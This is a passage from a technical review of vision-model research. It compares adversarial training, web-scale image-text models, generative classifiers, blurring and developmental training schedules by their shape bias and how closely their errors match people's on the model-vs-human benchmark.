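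About 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, but these errors do not hold ordinary networks back. Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million photographs, then trained one new ResNet-50 on CLIP's single best answer for each photograph and another on the probabilities CLIP gave to every category. Neither was much better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on any of the benchmark's measures. The experiment did not test the effect of training on full captions.

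Geirhos and colleagues also tested a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 in place of the transformer. It did poorly on almost every image set except photographs reduced to their fine detail. Learning to match images with text, even on a web-scale dataset, is evidently not enough to give a ResNet-50 the transformer version's advantage. They concluded that CLIP's objective works well only with its architecture. The experiments did not include a transformer trained on CLIP's images with ordinary category labels, which would show whether the text matters.

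A much larger transformer has since scored well without training on captions. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues trained ViT-22B to classify about 4 billion images into 30,000 categories. They then fine-tuned it on ImageNet at three image sizes and tested each version with the model-vs-human software, which averages the scores in the same way as the 2021 study. The version for the largest images had the highest error consistency in their comparison. The version for the smallest images had the highest OOD accuracy, and the middle one came closest to people's accuracy, so it is hard to call any one version the most human-like. ViT-22B also had both more parameters and more data than earlier models, so it is unclear from these results which of the two helped.

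Accuracy can also improve without a change in error consistency. Wolff and colleagues' baseline image-text model is seven points more accurate on the benchmark than CLIP was in 2021, but its error consistency is the same.

### Adversarial training in other networks

The 2021 benchmark tested adversarial training in only one architecture. Gavrikov and colleagues extended the test to larger and smaller convolutional networks and to XCiT, a type of vision transformer. All of these models were trained only on ImageNet. The next table compares ordinary networks with versions adversarially trained at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Geirhos and colleagues tested two of the same ResNet-50s, and the scores agree to within 0.001, so the results of the two studies are comparable.

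| Network | OOD accuracy, ordinary | OOD accuracy, robust | Error consistency, ordinary | Error consistency, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.0% | 47.5% | 0.186 | 0.226 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.179 | 0.247 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 57.3% | 55.4% | 0.192 | 0.240 |
| XCiT-S12 | 68.9% | 60.6% | 0.195 | 0.241 |

Error consistency rises by 0.04 to 0.07 in every case, and training the convolutional networks with an l2 budget of 3 gives similar gains. The evidence for transformers is thinner, because only the smallest XCiT had an ordinary version for comparison. A medium-sized robust XCiT scored 0.248 and a large one 0.227, so size did not reliably help here either.

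The medium-sized model is strong evidence for adversarial training. It has 46 million parameters and learned from 1.28 million images, yet its error consistency with people is higher than that of every web-scale model in the 2021 study except CLIP. Its out-of-distribution accuracy, 60.9%, is well below that of the web-scale models.

Average accuracy falls because large losses on some image sets outweigh gains on others. The table below shows six of these sets. "Fine detail only" means high-pass filtered photographs, which keep edges and fine patterns but lose broad areas of light and dark. "Displaced detail" is the first of three sets called eidolons, in which small parts of the picture are out of place.

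| Image set | People | ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | XCiT-S12 | Robust XCiT-S12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 66% | 84% | 29% | 99% | 48% |
| Noise | 55% | 38% | 26% | 56% | 40% |
| Rotation | 85% | 74% | 64% | 81% | 71% |
| Fine detail only | 46% | 34% | 31% | 70% | 37% |
| Displaced detail | 61% | 49% | 64% | 55% | 67% |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 48% | 59% | 62% | 64% |

The robust networks' most serious loss is on low-contrast images, where they recognise far fewer images than people do, while the ordinary networks recognise more. Noise and rotation also harm the robust networks more than the ordinary ones. But lower accuracy can bring a model closer to human performance. When images contain only fine detail, the ordinary XCiT beats people by 23 points, while the robust version is 9 points behind them.

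Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that the losses occur on images that differ from photographs in their mix of coarse and fine detail. Attacks within the budget barely change this mix, so adversarial training doesn't train a network on such images. This explanation fits the losses on contrast and noise, but it fits blurred photographs less well, because the robust ResNet-50 with an l2 budget of 3 recognised slightly more of them than the ordinary one.

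A robust network can make more mistakes and still become more consistent with people, if it fails on images that people find harder. The gain in consistency could also come from sets such as silhouettes, where the robust ResNet-50's accuracy is closer to people's, which allows a higher kappa.

ResNet-50's accuracy rises most on cue-conflict images, where the correct answer is the shape, going from 17% to 43%. But this set makes up only one seventeenth of the average kappa. Even if kappa on the set had risen from zero to the new limit of about 0.36, the average would have risen by only 0.02, and it actually rose by 0.068. The robust network must therefore have come closer to people's errors on other images as well.

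### What happens when images get harder?

An average can also hide how a model behaves as images become harder to recognise. Xu and colleagues grouped the benchmark's images by how difficult they were for people and tested 31 models on 14 of the image sets. They measured agreement using both error consistency and the tendency to give the same wrong answer, then divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another.

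No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Convolutional networks did fairly well on moderate distortions, but their error consistency with people fell almost to zero under severe blur and noise. Image-text models did especially well under severe blur. However, the versions of CLIP with convolutional image networks, like ordinary convolutional networks, were closer to people on moderate distortions than on severe ones. This supports the earlier evidence that CLIP's architecture matters as well as its training.

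The convolutional networks and most of the transformers in this study were trained on ImageNet, while the image-text models were trained on much larger collections. The image-text models' lead could therefore come from the text, the extra data or both. Xu and colleagues did not test any robust models, so their results cannot show whether adversarial training would keep convolutional networks from collapsing under severe distortion.

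### Images that the web does not contain

A model may score well on distorted photographs only because it has seen similar distortions before. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found noisy, blurred and badly compressed pictures in LAION, a public collection of web images used to train many image-text models. They therefore designed six distortions that the web is unlikely to contain. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with small square "stickers" cut from other photographs. A third shifts strips of the image sideways and separates its colours for a "glitched" look. The others redraw the picture in short vertical lines, cover it with geometric shapes, or lighten and darken its parts in a checkerboard pattern.

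They checked that these images were unfamiliar by comparing CLIP's representations of different image collections. The new images were much further from LAION (a distance of about 70) than those in ImageNet-C, an older test made of common distortions (about 40). Training a large web-scale transformer on examples of the new distortions raised its accuracy from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 25% to 67% on stickers. A model whose web training data included the older distortions could have gained a similar advantage on the 2021 benchmark.

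Nineteen people each classified 600 of the new images. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the 2021 experiments. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" row below combines the top scores of different people.

| | All six distortions | Glitched | Checkerboard | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 47.0% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 29.1% |
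| Best person on each | 55.2% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 35.7% |
| EVA-G, a large transformer | 67.5% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 53.4% |
| CLIP, large version | 57.8% | 68.2% | 98.6% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 46.2% | 84.4% | 38.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 7.0% |

The best models do well even on distortions they have probably never seen, so seeing distortions in training cannot explain all of their accuracy. None of the 16 vision models in the main results had adversarial training, so the comparison does not cover it.

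The models' pattern of successes is not very humanlike. On the checkerboard images, the large CLIP is right almost every time, while the average person is right about half the time. EVA-G's lead on stickers is also suspicious, because at the strongest level the stickers hide more than 90% of the object. Li and colleagues think some models identify such objects from the background still visible.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are multimodal language models from 2024, which can describe images as well as classify them. Both came close to the best people in overall accuracy, but they made some mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. When either model got a sticker image wrong, it typically named something shown on the stickers instead of the larger picture. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such errors are.

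Error consistency between the models and people reached at most about 0.4 to 0.45. Li and colleagues say this is similar to the range for older models, and they conclude that the new models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. The numbers support that conclusion only weakly, because just one person viewed each image, which leaves no measure of how well people agree with one another on these images.

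The method of calculating kappa may also have raised the LAION-C scores. Each model appears to have been compared with one long list of human answers, whereas the 2021 benchmark calculates kappa separately at each level of distortion. Suppose a person and a model are both right on 90% of easy images and 20% of hard ones, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. Their kappa is zero within each group, but 0.49 when the two groups are combined in equal numbers. A score of 0.4 on LAION-C could therefore mean little more than that people and models both find heavily distorted images difficult.

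## Which models rely on shape rather than texture?

Shape bias is the measure on which adversarial training has looked most human-like. In the 2021 benchmark, Geirhos and colleagues found that shape bias rose with every increase in the attack budget. The robust networks had a stronger shape bias than nearly all the other models, though some were trained on far more images.

### How much shape do robust networks recognise?

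Shape bias excludes answers that match neither shape nor texture. Gavrikov and colleagues instead reported shape accuracy, the share of all cue-conflict images for which a network's answer matches the shape.

| Network | Ordinary | Robust, l2 budget 3 | Robust, l-infinity budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19.6% | 44.3% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 17.4% | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 18.3% | 43.3% | 44.9% |
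| XCiT-S12 | 25.5% | – | 46.8% |
| XCiT-L12 | – | – | 48.8% |

Adversarial training roughly doubles shape accuracy, or more than doubles it, in every network that also has a normally trained version for comparison, except XCiT-S12, where the gain is slightly smaller. Neither the perturbation norm nor the size of the network makes much difference. XCiT-L12 has ten times as many parameters as ResNet-18 but scores only a few points higher.

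People name the shape in 77.6% of these images, although their shape bias is 96%. These figures imply that people name the texture in about 3% of the images and give some other answer in about a fifth. A model that always named the shape would therefore outperform people on this task.

Shape accuracy sets a minimum for shape bias, but calculating the exact value also requires the number of texture answers. Shape bias excludes 80 of the set's 1,280 images because their shape and texture come from the same category. Even if the robust ResNet-50 got all 80 right, it must have named the shape in about 40% of the other 1,200. Its shape bias is therefore at least about 40%, compared with 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and it is higher if any of its answers matched neither shape nor texture.

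### Why more data does not guarantee a higher score

Models trained at large scale range from middling to very high shape bias. ViT-22B, trained on about 4 billion labelled images, has a shape bias of 87%. OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, the image-text model that Wolff and colleagues used as their baseline, was trained on 2 billion images and scores only 60%. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) also reports about 60% for an earlier CLIP transformer trained on 400 million images.

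ViT-22B and OpenCLIP differ in several ways besides the amount of data, including how they produce an answer. ViT-22B was fine-tuned on ImageNet, while OpenCLIP compared each image with the names of the 16 categories. Fine-tuning on ImageNet evidently need not lead to a texture bias, although ordinary networks trained on ImageNet tend to follow texture. It could still have lowered ViT-22B's shape score, but only a test of the same model before and after fine-tuning would show its effect.

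Input resolution also affects shape bias. Wolff and colleagues steadily raised OpenCLIP's shape bias by blurring or shrinking the test images, without retraining. Low resolution probably doesn't explain ViT-22B's lead, however, because its 87% comes from a version that takes images 384 pixels wide, compared with 224 for OpenCLIP.

The evidence on patch size is weaker. Gavrikov and colleagues suggested in 2023 that cutting an image into patches might itself favour shape. Their example, ConvMixer, is a network that starts with patches but otherwise uses convolutions. It named the shape in 22.7% of images, compared with 17.4% for ResNet-50, but it was also more accurate on ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues tested three smaller OpenCLIP models by training a simple classifier on top of each. On the original cue-conflict images, one model with 16-pixel patches showed a significant preference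 for shape. Neither a model with 32-pixel patches nor a larger one with 16-pixel patches did, so the results show no clear effect of patch size.

Training on captions seems to increase shape bias more in some architectures than in others. In the 2021 benchmark, it was associated with a higher shape bias in CLIP's transformer version but not in its convolutional version. Captions aren't necessary for a high shape bias, since ViT-22B achieved one after training on category labels alone.

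### What a language model adds

A vision-language model connects an image encoder, often taken from CLIP, to a language model so that people can ask it questions about a picture. In 2024, Gavrikov and colleagues tested such models on the cue-conflict images in two tasks. In the first, the models chose among the 16 categories. In the second, the models wrote a short description, and another program worked out the category from it.

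When choosing a category, the models had shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8%. Among those that could do both tasks, shape bias averaged 61.6% for choosing and 63.9% for describing. Descriptions matched one of the two cues less often than choices did (71.0% versus 78.9%), mainly because many descriptions were too vague to identify any category.

These scores are far above the 22% of an ordinary ResNet-50, but the language model may not be the reason. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 vision-language models with their own image encoders and found that the models' shape bias ranged from 9.5 points below the encoder's to 7.4 points above it. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction, and the average across all 11 is almost exactly zero. Most of these models share one encoder, so the 11 comparisons are not independent.

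The language model does change individual answers, though, since the combined models did not fail on exactly the same images as their encoders. In three models whose probabilities could be examined, the language model assigned nearly all the probability to one answer. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, one of the three, the two most probable answers were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. The encoder may supply information about both cues, but the final answer largely reflects only one.

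A prompt can change whether a model relies more on shape or texture. Different prompts moved InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias between 49% and 72% with little effect on accuracy. Some were direct requests for the shape or the texture. Others came from an automated search, in which a second language model proposed prompts and revised them based on their scores. The search used the test images themselves, so its prompts might work less well on new images. Pushing models towards texture was generally easier than pushing them further towards shape.

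Instructions also change people's answers. People's shape bias fell from 96% to about 70% when experimenters told them to identify the texture and ignore the shape. Shape bias therefore depends partly on how an observer understands the task, which makes it harder to compare people with classifiers that receive no instructions.

The benefit of scale also looks smaller when measured by shape accuracy. A vision-language model with the average scores above (78.9% of answers matching either cue, 61.6% of those matching the shape) would name the shape in about 49% of the images. The robust XCiT-L12, trained only on ImageNet, has almost the same shape accuracy. Its figure includes the 80 images whose shape and texture don't conflict, so its accuracy on the rest could be as low as 45%, which is still close to 49%. The vision-language models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

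### A third route: simulating how eyesight develops

Training can raise shape bias without adversarial attacks or a larger dataset. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) varied the clarity of a network's images during training. They collected measurements of people's eyesight from birth to age 25 and fitted curves for sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity. The first training images are blurred and grey, with their weaker patterns removed. Later images gradually become normal, and all the tests use normal images.

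The contrast step breaks an image into waves of different widths and deletes those too weak for a person of the simulated age to see. The threshold at age *t*, in months, is

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(|t/\lambda|,\,1)}$$

where *P*max is the power of the strongest wave in the image and *C*ₜ is contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The settings β and λ control how high the threshold starts and how fast it falls. When contrast sensitivity reaches 1, the threshold is zero and the image keeps all its waves.

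Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34. One version of their staged training diet raised this to 0.70 and also raised accuracy by two points. A second reached 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. The third, which spent longest on the early stages, reached 0.90. These figures are medians across the 16 test categories, so the third model's small lead over ViT-22B's 0.87 deserves little weight, but it used less than a thousandth as many training images as ViT-22B.

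Contrast mattered more than blur. The version with all three changes had a shape bias of 0.85. Keeping only the contrast schedule gave 0.73, and keeping only the blur gave 0.41, though each combination was trained only once. Lu and colleagues explain that strong, broad waves carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones look more like texture, so removing the weak ones leaves mostly shape. They also showed the network the same mixture of degraded images in random order. Its shape bias was lower than with the normal order, which suggests that seeing poorly at the start helps beyond the effect of the degraded images themselves.

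Lu and colleagues then compared the diet with adversarial training. The adversarially trained model had a lower shape bias than all three versions of the diet, well below the human range, and took 4.62 times as long to train as the second version. However, adversarial training's effect on shape bias depends on the perturbation budget. They trained with l-infinity budgets from 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255, up to 4/255, and a network trained at the low end would probably gain little. The comparison also used only one training run per model. It is good evidence that the diet can raise shape bias in relatively little training time, but weaker evidence about how far adversarial training can raise it.

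### Does a high score mean that a model recognises shapes?

Lu and colleagues warn that a high shape bias on cue-conflict images may not show that a network relies on shape. They tested networks on IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures that hide the shape of an object, such as a teapot or a guitar, in a scene, such as a forest or a market. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled images has one of the highest shape biases on cue-conflict images, but it identified only 14.3% of the hidden shapes. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified 8.7%, a CLIP transformer 15.5%, and the most shape-biased network trained on their diet 36.2%. In plots of the networks' representations, both the adversarially trained model and the ordinary one grouped the pictures mainly by scene.

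A stricter test removes the advantage a model can gain just by ignoring texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses generated pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A model scores a point only if it names both objects correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about 1% of the time.

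| Model | Pairs with both objects correct |
|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, an image-text model | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14, an image-text model | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels or text | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on category labels | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| BagNet-33, limited to small areas of the image | 5.5% |

Robust networks' shape bias rose with the adversarial budget, but their score on these pairs did not. Training on restyled images also raised shape bias without raising the score. Across all 86 models, the two measures correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

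The scores are all close to multiples of 1/72, which suggests the test had about 72 pairs. A test that small could miss a modest benefit from adversarial training, but it is large enough to separate SigLIP from the ordinary transformer. Those two models have the same basic design and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. They differ in their training data and their use of text, so the comparison does not show which produced the gap. DINOv2 does well without text, which suggests that captions may help but are not essential.

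Kim and colleagues' test of clean shapes and textures also favours scale. All three OpenCLIP models and all three DINOv2 models significantly preferred shape, while adversarial training brought no significant shift towards shape and did not improve recognition of either cue. Kim and colleagues had expected large image-text models to favour shape, and the adversarial training result also matched their assumptions. The anagram test is useful here because it reaches a similar result by a different method.

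These findings are compatible with robust networks' higher shape accuracy on cue-conflict images. If adversarial training mainly weakens the influence of texture, a network will classify more of those images by shape without getting any better at recognising shape alone.

The newer tests therefore change the ranking. On the original images, robust networks did better than nearly all their rivals in 2021, and scale later gave ViT-22B a very high score too. On tests of recognising shapes or the arrangement of an object's parts, large models trained on varied data are clearly ahead, and adversarial training brings no measurable gain.

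Part of that lead may come from architecture. The robust networks in both newer tests were convolutional, while the leading large models were transformers, which can combine information directly over long distances. Doshi and colleagues found that DINOv2's score collapsed when they stopped its middle layers from combining information across more than one or two patches. Testing a robust transformer such as XCiT on the anagrams would help show whether adversarial training or the convolutional design limits the robust networks' scores.

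Burgert and colleagues challenge the older claim that convolutional networks prefer texture, but their main comparison includes no robust networks, so it cannot show whether scale and diverse data match adversarial training. Among the models they compared, CLIP came closest to people. When the squares of an image were shuffled, CLIP kept about 76% of its accuracy, as people did. DeiT, a transformer designed to learn from ImageNet alone, kept 73%, so most of this resemblance does not require web-scale data. A better training recipe also raised the share ResNet-50 kept from 28% to 62% without changing its architecture.

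Researchers can read the shuffling test in opposite ways. *The Shape of Events* (2026), which trains networks to give more weight to edges, treats a steeper fall in accuracy after shuffling as evidence that they use shape more. It also acknowledges that choosing shape on cue-conflict images does not prove reliance on shape, and describes its own result only as a shift in preference. But in Burgert and colleagues' experiment, people lost less accuracy than nearly every network, so a steeper fall would make a model less like people even if it does rely more on shape.

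## How much of the gain comes from ignoring fine detail?

Adversarial training raises both shape bias and error consistency. Blurring the test images can also raise both scores, without extra training. Robust models may therefore do well on these two measures mainly because they ignore fine detail.

Researchers describe detail in terms of spatial frequency. In a photograph of a fence with ten evenly spaced white posts, the brightness rises and falls ten times from one side to the other, so the fence has a spatial frequency of ten cycles per image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns like this one, with different widths, directions and strengths. In a picture of a zebra, the wide waves (low frequencies) carry the outline of the body, and the narrow ones (high frequencies) carry the sharp edges of the stripes. Low-pass filtering keeps the wide waves and removes the narrow ones.

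Shrinking an image is a form of low-pass filtering. Each cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark pixel, so a picture 224 pixels wide can hold up to 112 cycles across its width, while one 64 pixels wide can hold only 32.

### An image generator as a classifier

Interest in fine detail began with a surprising result from image generators. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested Imagen, a Google diffusion model that makes pictures from text. Diffusion models learn to generate images by removing noise from noisy ones.

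To classify a picture, they added random noise to it and had Imagen restore it once for each of the 16 categories, using prompts such as "A bad photo of a dog". The category whose restored picture was closest to the original became the answer. They averaged over many amounts of noise:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{k}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\,w_t\,\|x - \tilde{x}(x_t, y_k, t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Here *x* is the test image, *x*ₜ is the same image with random noise ε added at level *t*, and x̃ is the image restored for category *y*ₖ. The weight *w*ₜ makes lightly noised versions count for more.

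They tested two other generators in a similar way and compared all three with CLIP on the model-vs-human benchmark.

| Classifier | Input width in pixels | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 64 | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 256 | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 224 | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 224 | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |

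Imagen's shape bias was slightly above the human average of 96%, and its error consistency was the highest of any model at the time. Jaini and colleagues suggested that learning to generate images, rather than just label them, might make a model more human-like. That would support an old theory that people recognise objects with the help of an internal model of how images arise.

They also suspected that the noise used in diffusion training raises shape bias. The restored pictures usually lacked texture, and across models, accuracy on blurred images correlated with shape bias (0.59). Training an ordinary ResNet-50 on noisy images raised its shape bias from 21% to 57%. Adding noise to the test images as well raised it to 78%, but error consistency with humans fell to 0.18, below the 0.21 of the network trained without noise. Noise can therefore produce a high shape bias without making errors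 more human-like.

Prompt wording also accounts for some of the difference between CLIP and the generators. The generators used a single prompt, and CLIP's shape bias was 23 points higher with one prompt than with 80, although its accuracy was much lower.

### Blurring the images for an unchanged model

Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen's base model takes images only 64 pixels wide, so it never receives the finest detail. To test whether this simpler difference could explain its scores, they removed fine detail from the images given to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, which is not a generator and was not specially trained on blurred images.

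They removed fine detail in two ways. They shrank each image to 64 pixels and enlarged it again, which reproduces Imagen's loss of detail without changing the size of the input. They also tried a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The best blur had a width (σ) of 2.5 pixels. On an image 224 pixels wide, that halves the contrast of patterns at about 17 cycles per image and removes over 90% of it at 32 cycles. The model's parameters stayed the same throughout, and the human answers still came from people who had seen the images without the added blur.

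| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 0.43 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 60% | 0.28 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 pixels | 91% | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 96% | 0.37 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 95% | 0.38 | 73% |

Blurring closed 60% of the gap in error consistency between OpenCLIP and people, and both methods raised the model's score well above Imagen's 0.31. The gains appeared across every kind of distortion in the benchmark. As blur increased, shape bias kept rising, but error consistency peaked and then fell.

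The blurred model also has the same average accuracy as people, which makes a high error consistency easier to reach, but lower accuracy alone would not have produced the gain. If OpenCLIP had instead got a random 8% of its previously correct answers wrong, its accuracy would also have fallen to 72%, but its error consistency would have dropped to about 0.24 (calculated as if the benchmark were one set of images). The blur must have changed which images the model got wrong, bringing its errors closer to people's. When Wolff and colleagues tried the opposite filter, which removes coarse detail, accuracy fell sharply and error consistency was low.

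### Is blur the best filter?

A Gaussian blur is only one possible filter, so Wolff and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained a filter to maximise error consistency. The filter could strengthen or weaken each spatial frequency separately in each direction.

For each image, they worked out whether a right or a wrong answer would match people's results better. If a right answer would, they adjusted the filter to make the model choose the correct category. Otherwise, they adjusted it towards the wrong category to which the model already gave the highest probability. The filter had 12,544 adjustable values, and there were fewer than 12,000 images to fit them to, so they added penalties that kept the filter simple and smooth.

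The resulting filter kept mostly low frequencies, and its images looked the same as blurred ones. Its error consistency of 0.38 is only 0.01 above that of the plain blur. Even this small advantage may be an overestimate, because the filter was trained and tested on the same images.

### What people can see in a fifth of a second

Blurring may work because people in the benchmark did not receive all the fine detail either. The eye's optics blur an image slightly, and the first stages of visual processing weaken some frequencies more than others. Vision scientists summarise these effects with the contrast sensitivity function. They measure it by showing people striped patterns and finding the faintest contrast at which the stripes are visible. Sensitivity is 1 divided by that contrast, so people who need a contrast of 1% have a sensitivity of 100.

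People's sensitivity to a striped pattern depends on how long they see it as well as on how fine the stripes are. They are most sensitive to stripes of medium width when they have unlimited time, but to wider stripes when the exposure is brief, so vision then works more like a low-pass filter. The benchmark's images were on screen for only 200 milliseconds.

Wolff and colleagues calculated a sensitivity curve for a 200-millisecond flash from measurements published in 1979. Those measurements used moving and flickering stripes, so the researchers had to work out how a flash combines different rates of flicker. They then looked for the Gaussian blur that best matched the curve, giving more weight to low spatial frequencies because photographs contain more of them. The best match had a width of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur with the highest error consistency.

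They also used the human curve as the filter, which gave an error consistency of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from that of the best blur. This result is stronger evidence than the learned filter's, because the curve came from separate experiments rather than from a search for the highest benchmark score.

If this explanation is right, some of the measured gap between people and models comes from differences in their visual input rather than in how they recognise objects. It also predicts that the best amount of blur decreases as people get longer to look. Testing this would be difficult because, with more time, people would make fewer errors, a larger share of those errors would be random lapses, and people would start moving their eyes.

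### Does blur help other models?

Wolff and colleagues repeated the test with several sizes of OpenCLIP and with older models, including Noisy Student, SWSL and BiT-M. Some blur improved both scores for almost every model. The gains were especially large for OpenCLIP models that divide images into small patches, perhaps because small patches make a model rely more on fine texture.

An ordinary ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% with a blur of 3 pixels, slightly more than the 78% that Jaini and colleagues achieved by training a ResNet-50 with noise and testing it on noisy images. This shows that a filter can easily change the score, but not that the network became good at recognising shapes.

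### Generative training may still matter

Low resolution cannot explain all the results from image generators. Stable Diffusion and Parti take much larger images than Imagen but still have shape biases above 90%. Imagen, the only one of the three limited to 64 pixels, was also the only one with a higher error consistency than CLIP with 80 prompts. Low resolution therefore explains Imagen's human-like errors better than it explains the high shape bias of generators in general.

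A more controlled experiment suggests that generative training has an effect of its own. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 versions of one convolutional network design, all of the same size and on the same data. The versions differed in how much weight they gave to labelling images and to estimating how probable an image is. Shape bias rose to nearly 70% as the probability task gained weight. Error consistency was highest with a mixture of the two tasks, though still below that of Imagen and Stable Diffusion.

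These results don't rule out ignoring fine detail as the mechanism. Chang Ortega and colleagues also altered cue-conflict images in small steps to make them more probable under each network. In networks with enough generative training, this weakened fine texture, preserved the overall shape and raised shape bias further. Generative training may therefore be one way to teach a network to give fine detail less weight.

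### Is adversarial training a learned blur?

Adversarial training could have the same effect. In 2023, Gavrikov and colleagues argued that attacks can fool ordinary networks by slightly changing the fine and medium detail that carries texture. To resist these attacks, a network has to rely more on coarse detail, which carries overall shape. That would explain why robust networks more often classify cue-conflict images by shape.

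More direct evidence comes from hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, varied the cutoff frequency between the two photographs to find where a network was equally likely to name either object. On CIFAR-10, this cutoff was lower for all the robust networks than for ordinary ones, so the robust networks needed fewer of the first photograph's low frequencies to name its object.

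Li and colleagues then trained ordinary networks with a fixed blur in front of them. They plotted each network's accuracy on distorted images against its preference for coarse detail. The adversarially trained networks lay close to the curve formed by networks with different amounts of blur, as expected if adversarial training works like a blur. But on ImageNet the match was looser, and the comparison included only two adversarially trained networks. Li and colleagues suggest that some features robust networks use in larger images may not be coarse.

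Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that units in robust models are closer than units in non-robust models to neurons in V1, the first visual area of a monkey's cortex, in the spatial frequencies they prefer.

A preference for coarse detail doesn't guarantee a preference for shape. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 ResNet-50s trained in different ways and calculated how much of its accuracy each one kept after low-pass filtering. This correlated with shape bias at 0.66, but there were clear exceptions. A network trained on restyled images kept 56% of its accuracy and had a shape bias of 81%. The ordinary network kept more of its accuracy (63%) but had a shape bias of only 21%.

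### Where the blur explanation falls short

Ignoring fine detail does not easily explain why the robust networks lose so much accuracy on low-contrast images. Lowering an image's contrast weakens coarse and fine detail by the same proportion, so a network that only ignored fine detail should have no special difficulty with these images.

Robust networks also don't recognise blurred images especially well. People recognise 56% of the benchmark's blurred photographs, an ordinary XCiT-S12 recognises 47%, and the robust version only 40%. A network that had learned to rely on coarse detail should have done better.

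Adversarial training may teach networks to ignore faint detail, whether coarse or fine, because the perturbation budget limits the size of a change but not its spatial frequency. Ignoring faint detail would look much like blurring in a normal photograph, where most faint detail is also fine, but not in a low-contrast one, where the whole object is faint. This explanation is speculative, but it fits Lu and colleagues' finding that removing weak spatial-frequency components during training raised shape bias more than blurring did.

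Another objection comes from experiments that add noise instead of removing detail. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, had 14 people and 76 networks classify grey, low-contrast photographs with noise added in one frequency range at a time. If noise in one range makes an object hard to recognise, the observer is probably using information from that range.

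People were sensitive to noise in a band one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, and a robust ResNet-50 had the widest. Stronger adversarial training generally widened the band, so noise disrupted recognition at more frequencies, including some where it did not affect people. A simple blur, by contrast, should have made a network less sensitive to noise at high frequencies.

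However, this test used images at only 20% of their original contrast, which robust networks find difficult even without noise. If such a network is already close to failing, a little noise at almost any frequency may make it fail, so its band will look wide. Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the test with a correction for each network's accuracy on low-contrast images and found that most robust networks had relatively narrow bands. Their discussion of the trend is not entirely consistent, but the original result depends on how the test handles contrast.

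### The missing experiment

With blurred input, the web-scale model OpenCLIP scores 0.37 on error consistency, higher than the robust networks tested so far. The best robust network that Gavrikov and colleagues compared in 2023 scored 0.25. Blurred OpenCLIP's shape bias also matches people's. But OpenCLIP is larger than those networks and was trained on far more data, so the comparison doesn't show whether blur and adversarial training work in the same way.

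No published study appears to have blurred the inputs of robust models on this benchmark. Wolff and colleagues did not test adversarially trained networks, and Gavrikov and Keuper measured accuracy on filtered photographs rather than agreement with people.

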